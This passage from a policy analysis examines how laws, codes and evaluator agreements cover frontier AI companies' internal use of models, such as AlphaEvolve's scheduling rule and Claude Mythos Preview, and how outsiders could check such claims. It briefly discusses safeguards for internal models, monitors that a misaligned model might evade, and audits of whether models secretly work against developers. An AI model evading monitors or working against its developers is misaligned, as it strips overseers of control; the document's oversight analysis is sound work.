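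Size is a poor test of whether work counts as scientific research, since the Large Hadron Collider is research on an enormous scale. Purpose is a better test, but a general discovery about training can later become part of a commercial model. The answer is fairly clear for data centres and chips, because a company that uses AI to get more work out of its machines is improving its production process.

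Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. This would cover Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview but not the months of staff use that followed. The boundary is not entirely clear, however, because Anthropic was still training the model when staff began relying on it.

Under Recital 97, the duties on models also do not apply if a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and nobody's rights are affected. This limit may matter more for infrastructure than the research exemption does. Scheduling is clearly essential to a cloud-computing business, but it is less clear whether a model that helps write a slightly better scheduler is.

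### What the Code of Practice asks about use in development

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories prepare a Model Report for regulators, which under Measure 7.1 must describe how the model has been used, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so.

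These are the most specific questions about AI-assisted development in any of the laws or codes discussed here. The American summaries cover internal use only as a source of catastrophic risk, whereas a Model Report should describe the use itself. However, the report is written for regulators, and the term "high-level" allows a very short answer.

Kwon and Casper point out that a Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, they say, regulators mainly receive a general description of safety procedures. But they also accept that recital 97 would treat most working internal models as being on the market, in which case those models should have Model Reports too. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and which one is right determines whether European regulators receive detailed information about an unreleased model.

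Signatories must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it.

### Federal rules, mostly out of public view

The federal government has relied on a voluntary arrangement. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to develop a review process for frontier models, and leading AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting in early August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government did not plan to publish the process. The June order also allows the government to classify the tests used to decide which models it covers, and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

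According to press accounts, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, preferably when it is nearly finished. Staff could therefore have been using a model for months before the government received it, and the arrangement might never apply to a model that the company did not intend to release.

During the review, companies would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit their own employees' use. If the accounts are accurate, this is a stricter control on internal deployment than anything in the state laws. But outsiders can't check the wording, and a company can avoid the restriction by not volunteering.

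The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Kwon and Casper analyse an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that refused to cooperate would break the law, but the ban would not stop it from using its model in-house.

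### Three gaps, and whether newer rules close them

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules as of January 2026: their scope is unclear, assessments take place at fixed points in time, and regulators lack independent information.

Their main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the word "extensively", which neither law defines. New York's final text still doesn't define it. But the gap is smaller than they suggest, because the word appears only in the requirement to review risk assessments before deciding on wider use. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries to the state have no such threshold. DIGIT could also settle the meaning through its power to write detailed rules.

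The second gap arises because internal systems change in small steps, and both state laws let the developer decide which changes are large enough to require new public disclosures. A company may assess a model in January, then train it on the company's own code and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change may look minor, although together they make the model much more capable.

DIGIT's filing dates make the timetable firmer but don't solve this problem. If a company makes a change on the first day of a quarter, the state may not learn of it for almost four months. The EU's code is stronger on paper because it requires an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially. It mentions access to additional tools as a possible reason for such a change, but the company still judges whether the change is material.

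New York has done the most to address the third gap. Unlike California, which has no register, it requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers, and it opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae.

The list will identify companies but not their models. Officials could probably have named most of the companies without it. They lack a way to find out whether OpenAI, for example, has a new internal model with access to its code, and companies don't have to report that when they register. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Other violations carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

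Hochul has said she is considering additions to the law. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes one, an emergency mechanism for shutting down an out-of-control model. It would not give officials more information about ordinary internal use.

### Whether a company would have to disclose an AI-written scheduling rule

Google began using AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule before any of these duties applied. Suppose Google, or a similar company, began using the same kind of rule in its data centres in February 2027.

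The rule itself is not a frontier model under the state laws, because it is a formula of a few lines with no training data and only one purpose. The Gemini models that helped write it could be frontier models if Google used more than 10^26 operations to train them. Running AlphaEvolve would then count as internal use of a frontier model, and Google's framework would have to cover the catastrophic risks of that use.

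The rule would still be very unlikely to appear in a report. It normally saves capacity, and no state law requires companies to disclose such savings. Even a disastrous fault might not have to be reported. If the rule caused a worldwide outage that cost customers $2 billion, the loss would exceed the financial threshold, assuming it qualified as property damage. But the outage would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because the model would not have helped to make a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded control.

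The EU's research exemption would not help Google, because saving capacity in working data centres is product-oriented. The exception for non-essential internal processes would not help much either, because Google sells access to Gemini, which puts the model on the market regardless of how the company uses it internally. If Google followed the Code of Practice, its Model Report would have to describe how Gemini had been used, and might mention infrastructure in general terms. The Code's wording fits AlphaEvolve's faster training kernel better than its scheduling rule, because the kernel contributed directly to developing a model.

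| Requirement | Would the scheduling rule appear? | Who would see the document |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: framework | No, only general procedures | The public |
| State laws: transparency report | No, internal work is not a required topic | The public |
| State laws: internal-use summary | Only if a risk assessment happened to discuss it | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | Possibly, in general terms | EU regulators |
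| Federal voluntary review | Almost certainly not, since it concerns models before release | Selected officials |

The result would be different if a general model ran the scheduler itself, with permission to move jobs and change settings across the company's data centres. A model with this access could do serious damage if it evaded control, so a careful developer would assess the risk and send the states a summary, which the public would still have no right to read.

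## Proposals for what companies should disclose, and the case for confidentiality

Existing laws require some reports on internal use but let companies decide most of what the reports contain. Charnock and colleagues offer the most specific proposal for filling this gap, a list of fifteen questions about models that do privileged work.

### Fifteen questions in four categories

| Category | What the developer would report |
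|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research ability; their share of the computing used to run models in-house; any large lead over public models, for example in hacking |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long the models work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards; how staff have tried to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how easy the models are to monitor |
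| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond; how it revises its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

The answers on capabilities would help outsiders judge how dangerous an internal model might be. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing models on RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of long programming tasks. They accept that the best models may soon score too high for either test to be informative.

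The proposed question about how much computing goes to internally deployed models, as opposed to public ones, is flawed because the two categories overlap. Under the proposal's definition, a public model counts as internally deployed once it does privileged work. A company that used one public model for everything would therefore report 100%, as would a company that used only secret models. Asking about unreleased models instead would avoid the problem.

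How a model is used matters because it determines how far a mistake could spread. A model that spends days generating training data for its successor unsupervised could do more lasting damage than one that answers engineers' questions. Charnock and colleagues also ask for evidence of attempts to defeat safeguards, since a monitor that nobody has tried to evade offers little assurance.

Under governance, the prohibited uses might include changing the model's own weights or reading customer data unsupervised. Charnock and colleagues also recommend disclosing recent incidents, but none of the fifteen questions covers them. This omission is strange, given how much outsiders learned from incidents in 2026.

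For companies unwilling to answer everything, they give priority to four questions, one from each category:

1. Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards does it use for internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and by what methods?

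Companies already publish partial answers to the second and third questions. An answer to the fourth would add the most. Anthropic has said that its staff "usually" review the work of Claude Mythos Preview, and a percentage would be much more informative. That percentage could still mislead if the company counted a quick glance as a review, or if the few unreviewed changes were the important ones, so the question about methods is also necessary.

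Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal deployment had been running, but decided this was less important. The omission matters for quiet deployments, because without a start date nobody can calculate how long the company took to disclose them.

### When a company would report

A developer could add a section on internal use to its system cards or publish a separate report at regular intervals. Charnock and colleagues prefer the separate report, which would be due every 90 days or whenever internal use changed significantly, whichever came sooner.

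They leave the exact meaning of "significantly" to later work, but point to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The guide recommends a report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that the model is safe to use. The company would update it when something undermined that argument, and a small change in risk would need only a short update.

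Charnock and colleagues add that companies should report new kinds of privileged work even if the existing safety argument still holds. This matters for infrastructure because a scheduling rule a few lines long would hardly undermine a safety argument.

The two deadlines would matter in different cases. If Anthropic had published a report just before its staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the next regular one would have been due around 25 May, seven weeks after the system card came out. Only a report on a significant change could have informed the public before the system card did. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule ran for more than a year before Google announced it. At least four regular reports would have been due in that time, even if nobody at Google had thought the rule significant.

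Frequent changes could also mean frequent reports, and Charnock and colleagues worry that companies would rush them. The company would still decide whether a change was significant, as it does under the state laws.

### Who should be told

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a summary with sensitive passages removed and give a fuller, confidential version to regulators and independent evaluators. For now, they would let each company decide what goes into each version. This is a weakness because the company has the strongest interest in keeping the public version short.

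Stix and colleagues recommend, as one of five proposals, that a company share important information with the staff who have access to a system and with selected government agencies. The public would get only minimal or high-level information, because the researchers fear that disclosing more could set off a race between companies.

In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney mainly want the US government to learn about internal systems through more extensive evaluations, and to give companies intelligence on the spies and hackers who might target them. Their article for AI Frontiers goes further and calls for mandatory transparency about companies' most capable internal systems, how the companies use them and how they plan to protect them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could also start its voluntary evaluations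 earlier in development. These measures would inform officials rather than the public, although Acharya and Delaney complain that the public can't see the dangers of internal models.

Disclosure only to officials also has critics. The government has published neither the procedure for its federal review of frontier models nor its evaluations. In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, objects that the public therefore can't judge whether the tests are any good. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories worry about a few dominant companies shaping the rules in private, in a way that could favour closed models with the government's approval.

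The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants companies to publicly share information about the automation of AI research. It also wants Congress to require transparency about incidents and risk management. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls companies' voluntary reports insufficient. Arnold asks for mandatory incident reporting, with power to investigate serious cases, and greater visibility into internal deployments.

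Confidential reports are useful only if officials have the time and skill to read them critically. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. Even a good confidential system needs public summaries, so that outside experts can spot what an overworked agency has missed.

### Trade secrets

A company may spend a year finding out that AI can improve a particular step in training. If it discloses this, its rivals learn that the search is worthwhile and can skip many of the dead ends, even without the code. Acharya and Delaney point out that a company with an AI system that speeds up research has every reason to keep the advantage to itself.

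Charnock and colleagues would limit public reports to general descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and give the details to regulators. This protects confidential details but can make the public reports almost useless, because "coding assistance" covers anything from completing a line of code to rewriting a data-centre scheduler.

They also suggest a short delay before companies publish how an internal model relates to their other models. A delay would also suit disclosures about infrastructure, and it is better than vague disclosure because many technical secrets lose value with age. Google eventually published the scheduling rule's code. A fixed maximum delay would let companies keep a temporary advantage without leaving the public uninformed indefinitely.

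### Security

Details of a monitoring system can help a thief, a dishonest employee or a misaligned model to evade it. Thieves who learn that a company has an exceptionally capable internal model also know what to steal. Theft is a real danger. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models, as Acharya and Delaney recount.

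The proposed remedy is to disclose the training that shapes a model's behaviour separately from the safeguards that catch violations. Companies can usually describe the training publicly without exposing a particular weakness. They would give details of the safeguards only to trusted reviewers, through the secure channels that auditors already use in other industries.

This works better than the remedy for trade secrets, since the public mainly needs to know that competent people have tried to break the safeguards. Reviewers can also strengthen the safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. But each additional recipient could leak the information, and an agency holding several companies' security plans would be an attractive target.

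A standard rating is another way to inform the public without publishing the plans. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for the security of AI companies, on which level 1 deters amateur hackers and level 5 withstands the most capable attackers. Google has said that Gemini 2.5 was "aligned with RAND SL2", the second level. Outsiders can use such statements to compare companies, though a low rating may also encourage thieves.

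### Reputation

If a company discloses that people review only 40% of the changes to its training process, it can expect bad headlines, while a competitor that reviews 10% and publishes nothing avoids them. Companies may also search less thoroughly for problems if they know they must publish what they find. Once a company has published a poor result, others can use it to argue that their own practices are good enough.

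Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers keep their findings confidential, but they concede that regulators might still object to what they read. That risk should remain, because giving regulators a chance to object is one purpose of the report. The unfairness to candid companies is a better reason for withholding information, but confidentiality does little to reduce it. A legal duty on companies to publish the same figures would do more. IFP's general test that policies should not systematically put more cautious companies at a disadvantage also supports such a duty.

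### Cost

A company has to find every model that does privileged work, agree on how to count reviews and run difficult tests. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work to come at the start, because later reports can reuse test results and the confidential summaries that states already require. They do not estimate how much money or staff time it would take.

Their argument is convincing for Anthropic, which already publishes system cards hundreds of pages long. It is less convincing for a company where thousands of engineers can connect models to new tools, because a list of internal uses would soon be out of date. Reporting by type of use rather than by individual tool would keep the work manageable.

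### Racing

If a company learns that a competitor has moved most of its computing power to automated research, it may rush to do the same and take less care over safety. Of the objections to disclosure, this is the hardest to answer, because the harm comes from accurate information reaching the people it is most likely to alarm.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish relative figures instead of raw ones, and give the most sensitive figures only to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. Relative figures would do little to reduce the risk that disclosure pushes competitors to race, because "Our internal use has quadrupled" could alarm a competitor as much as the number of chips. Charnock and colleagues elsewhere call this risk minimal because transparency improves oversight, but better oversight of one company does not stop another from reacting to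 what it discloses.

The case for confidentiality is somewhat weaker because companies already publish this kind of information when it suits them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced how much of their research work AI now does. Competitors have therefore already seen the most impressive figures, and further disclosure would mostly add less flattering ones, such as the share of work that nobody reviews. Disclosing safeguards could even start a more useful competition, in which companies try to match the most careful among them. Companies still have a strong case for keeping exact allocations of computing power and new research methods secret.

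### A report that nobody can check

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's report, because without access to the models and surrounding systems they could not tell whether it understated the risks. They still think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written statement can be held against them later.

That is a deterrent only if contrary evidence is likely to emerge. An employee or a court case might reveal that a company had lied about a dangerous model, but a false claim about who reviewed a kernel could easily go unnoticed forever. One solution is to give independent evaluators access to the models. IFP also recommends developing verification technology and building a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

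Detailed figures allow outsiders to do some checking even without access. Suppose a company reports that experts review every change to its training process, and that it has 50,000 changes a month and 20 reviewers. Over 20 working days, each reviewer must handle 125 changes a day, which leaves less than four minutes for each change in an eight-hour day. Readers would have good reason to doubt that the reviews were thorough. They could not make this calculation if the company reported only "100% reviewed".

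### Google's answers for AlphaEvolve

Google has already published enough about AlphaEvolve to answer parts of the three usage questions:

| Question | What Google has published | What remains blank |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of task does it do? | Job scheduling, kernels, a TPU circuit, database and compiler improvements, cache policies | Whether the list is complete, and which of the later results are in use |
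| How long does it work without human steering? | The search is automatic once an engineer has set it up; one search for cache policies took two days | How long the search for the scheduling rule ran, and how often engineers step in during a run |
| What share of changes to frontier model training does an expert review, and how? | For the Gemini kernel, tests on matrix shapes that the search had not used | The share of changes, and whether a person reviewed this one |

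Google has described human checks of the TPU circuit and the FlashAttention code, but has not said that either was a change to the training of a frontier model. The question about human review of such changes, one of the four priority questions, therefore remains unanswered.

Google has given a fairly full account of the tasks it uses AI for, mainly because it had successes to announce. A regular report would also have to include uses that were not newsworthy or that failed to save anything.

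Even complete answers to the fifteen questions would have left out facts that outsiders want, such as when use began and how much it saved. Google could have answered the question about tasks with "Gemini models help optimise our infrastructure", without mentioning a scheduling rule. But under the 90-day schedule, Google would have published that sentence by the end of 2024, and journalists could then have asked what it meant.

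### Whether efficiency tools need the same disclosure

The first argument for treating small, specialised systems more lightly is that they have limited ability to do harm, which is why Stix and colleagues left them out of their report. Google also changes its scheduler without AI, and nobody expects it to announce each change publicly. Acharya and Delaney want oversight to increase with a system's abilities, which would mean very little oversight for a scheduling rule a few lines long.

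On the other side, efficiency tools help companies develop more powerful AI. A single 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only a day, but 20 successive 1% savings would cut it to about 82 days. IFP warns that faster automated research could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare defences. Many people also rely on the infrastructure that these tools change. A mistake in a compiler, for example, can affect every program it compiles.

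These arguments call for different information. The danger that a system will misbehave depends on whether an AI is still making decisions, so companies should answer all fifteen questions about a general model that manages live servers. For finished code, tests of deception or hacking ability would not be informative. The useful facts are which part of the infrastructure changed and when, how much the change saved, who checked it, and whether engineers can reverse it, which they could not do for a circuit that has gone to the manufacturer.

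Such an entry would take up a paragraph in a regular report. If that gave away too much, a company could instead publish its total savings from AI-written changes over a year, which would show how much AI was contributing without revealing where.

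## What outside reviewers can check

When a company announces that an AI tool has improved its data centres or chips, it usually claims that the tool is in use, that use began at a certain time, that the effect has a certain size, that the AI caused the effect, and that the tool is safe. These claims need different evidence, and a company can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, Google's TPUs contain AlphaChip layouts, but researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip did better than older software would have.

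| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists and is in use | The code on live systems, or records of the model's work there | Staff; reviewers whom the company admits; anyone, after a publication or a leak |
| Use began on a certain date | Dated entries in the code history and rollout logs | Staff; admitted reviewers; a court |
| The effect has a certain size | Raw measurements from similar machines with and without the tool | The company; reviewers with access to the data |
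| The AI caused the effect | Records of what the AI proposed, and a trial in which people or older software tackle the same problem | The company; reviewers who can order new experiments |
| The tool is safe | For finished code, tests or a proof; for a general model, its permissions, records of its behaviour and attempts to provoke misconduct | Reviewers with access to the tool and the systems around it |

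One genuine document can prove that a tool exists. Establishing when its use began is harder, because a dated trace shows only that use had begun by then. For example, the time stamp in Meta's published kernel code doesn't show how long KernelEvolve had already been running. Anyone with the rollout logs could find the start date in minutes.

Small effects are hard to measure even with full access. Suppose the share of wasted capacity varies between groups of machines with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a new scheduling rule reduces it by 0.7 points. A reviewer comparing groups under the old and new rules would need about 147 groups under each before the difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Comparing each group with its own past would require fewer groups, but the reviewer could then mistake a change in customers' demand for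 an effect of the rule.

Search records can show that an AI wrote a piece of code, but not that the AI caused an improvement, because engineers might have found it without the AI. For example, Google's ordinary design software independently found the same saving as AlphaEvolve's first TPU circuit.

Evidence can never fully settle whether a general model is safe, because a sample can miss rare misconduct, as Anthropic's 24-hour test did. Even if 3,000 transcripts showed no misconduct, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, which could mean 50,000 to 100,000 cases a week among Anthropic's agents. A short piece of code is much easier to judge, because engineers can sometimes prove it gives the right answer for every input.

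### What outsiders can learn without access

The public's best check is to rerun published code, such as Meta's convolution kernel, but a successful rerun does not prove that the same code runs in production.

Customers can also rent TPUs from Google Cloud and measure their speed. This tests Google's claims about the chip, but not its claims about AI's contribution. If a new TPU is 40% faster than the last one, the gain may come from better memory, a newer manufacturing process or hundreds of circuit changes, and Google does not rent out a version without the AI-designed circuit for comparison. Renting a machine also doesn't show how the scheduler assigned it.

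Satellite images, building permits and electricity records give a rough idea of how much power a data centre uses. A 0.7% change at a 500-megawatt site is 3.5 megawatts, which ordinary variation in demand could easily hide. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule also lets Google run more jobs on the same machines, so it might raise power use slightly. Power records are better for tracking how fast a company is expanding than for detecting efficiency gains of this size.

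Patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing. They can show that a company had an idea by a certain date, but companies can patent methods they never use and keep valuable ones secret. Investor filings are stronger evidence than blog posts because misleading investors is illegal. However, they only have to cover what matters to investors, which may not include a saving of 0.7%.

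Leaks can show that a system exists and sometimes when it existed, as the drafts about Claude Mythos did. They are less useful for judging effects or safety because readers can't ask for the missing pages. An employee can explain what a document means, and may have seen the logs, measurements and failed attempts, but can lose their job for speaking out.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company, but not if they go to the press. The law would also do little for an engineer who knew that a company had exaggerated the benefit of a scheduling rule, although other whistleblower laws might apply. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the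 version of New York's RAISE Act they examined.

Such protection also matters for outside reviews, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, outside evaluators will learn less from interviewing staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

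### METR's review of a Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic let METR examine this part of the report, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reviewer can find in unpublished documents.

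Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

Five of the employees surveyed did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the others hard, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations. It also objected to the survey's wording, which told staff that the results would help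 rule out a higher risk level.

METR had access to the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's tracking of AI progress. It had also seen five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report. Anthropic could ask for redactions and, because the process was still a pilot, veto METR's whole review, but it did neither. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

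METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Reviewers would have no such public record for a model used only by its developer, so internal evidence would matter much more.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of new models. It officially began on 6 March, and METR (2026) published the results on 8 May. The review did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February.

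Charnock and colleagues call METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, the first cross-company assessment of internal-deployment risk.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

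Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

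CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held over the earlier review.

The exception for architecture could make claims about infrastructure harder to check. A reviewer needs to know the sizes of the matrices that a training kernel handles to check a speed-up, but Anthropic might withhold them because they reveal something about the model's design.

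METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

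Anthropic chooses all of these reviewers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that its criteria include competence and independence, which rules out, for example, evaluators who own Anthropic shares or receive funding from it. Its arrangement with the consulting company Accenture appears to conflict with the independence criterion. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

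Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the August Risk Report, so someone other than the company could choose the reviewer. The Trust had not requested one when Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR nevertheless published reviews of two of the report's sections in October and November, according to its list of updates.

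METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, came from a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying that the company made heavy redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Readers must therefore take METR's word for the conclusions instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR has less to gain from impressive figures, but other researchers cannot check the reasoning.

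### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the project, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and speak to the engineers responsible, ITPro reports. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments more narrowly, as evaluations of frontier models.

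Each assessor has a limited task:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Apollo Research** will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, including during internal use.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
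- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than an audit, although it also plans to publish findings.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams and choose which employees the teams interview. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that the assessors have no access to Slack and that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He welcomes the projects but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He is right that they fall short, because an employee who could not read the company's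 messages or choose whom to talk to would struggle to do the job.

Apollo's publication terms are unusually detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

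| Review | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer may see | What the reviewer may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | Anthropic | Selected internal documents and written answers | A review, subject to redactions and a veto |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what risk assessment staff see | Its own assessments, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute |
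| SecureBio on Anthropic's August report | Anthropic | Material for one chapter | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and staff | Two reports, with limits on evidence from interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | Findings, but no results on models that only OpenAI can use |

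The restriction on Transluce is the most damaging for anyone interested in internal deployment, because Transluce may examine an unreleased model and find a serious gap in the tests, yet be unable to tell the public.

Even generous access doesn't guarantee a thorough review. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones.

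### The White House accord and state audit laws

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The companies choose their own partners, and because the accord is voluntary, the government cannot use it to force anyone to give reviewers access to their systems or publish findings. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord.

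The accord matters for data centres and chips because its signatories include Google and Meta, which have made most of the detailed claims about AI-written schedulers and kernels. But OpenAI describes its own commitment as a commitment to independent assessments of safety controls. An auditor assessing safety controls would have no particular reason to check whether a scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

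Illinois will go further by legally requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. This should make it harder for a company to end reviews after a bad result. How much the public learns will depend on who picks the auditor, which internal systems the auditor can inspect and how much of the report is published. Because the law resembles California's, its auditors will probably pay little attention to efficiency figures either.

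A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help people find auditors, but being listed does not alone give an auditor access to a company or the right to publish what they find.

### How far the comparison with other inspectors holds

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs rejects the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Six people could not do a full audit, but they could easily answer a narrow question, such as when staff began using a model. The more important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them.

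Companies choose and pay their financial auditors, so payment alone does not make a review worthless. But financial auditors work to shared accounting standards, can be sued for negligence, and can compare a company's books with records from its bank and customers. Nobody outside Google has records of its wasted capacity to compare with Google's own, and no accepted rule exists for dividing credit for an improvement between an AI and the engineers who used it.

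A financial audit is still a useful model for checking start dates and savings. Google could hire an auditor to inspect the scheduling rule's rollout logs and recalculate the 0.7% saving from the original measurements. The auditor could publish the start date, the method and a range of error without disclosing how many machines Google has. This would check two self-reported claims at little cost, but it would not show that the AI deserved the credit.

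Nuclear inspection, which Kwon and Casper contrast with AI oversight, is a closer comparison for safety. The government employs the inspectors, who can see monitoring data as it comes in, and a plant's operator has no say over what they publish. But inspectors also have agreed limits for radiation, temperature and pressure, and most of the equipment they watch stays the same for years. An evaluator at an AI company has no equivalent limit for how much unsupervised work a model may do, and the model may be different by the time the report comes out.
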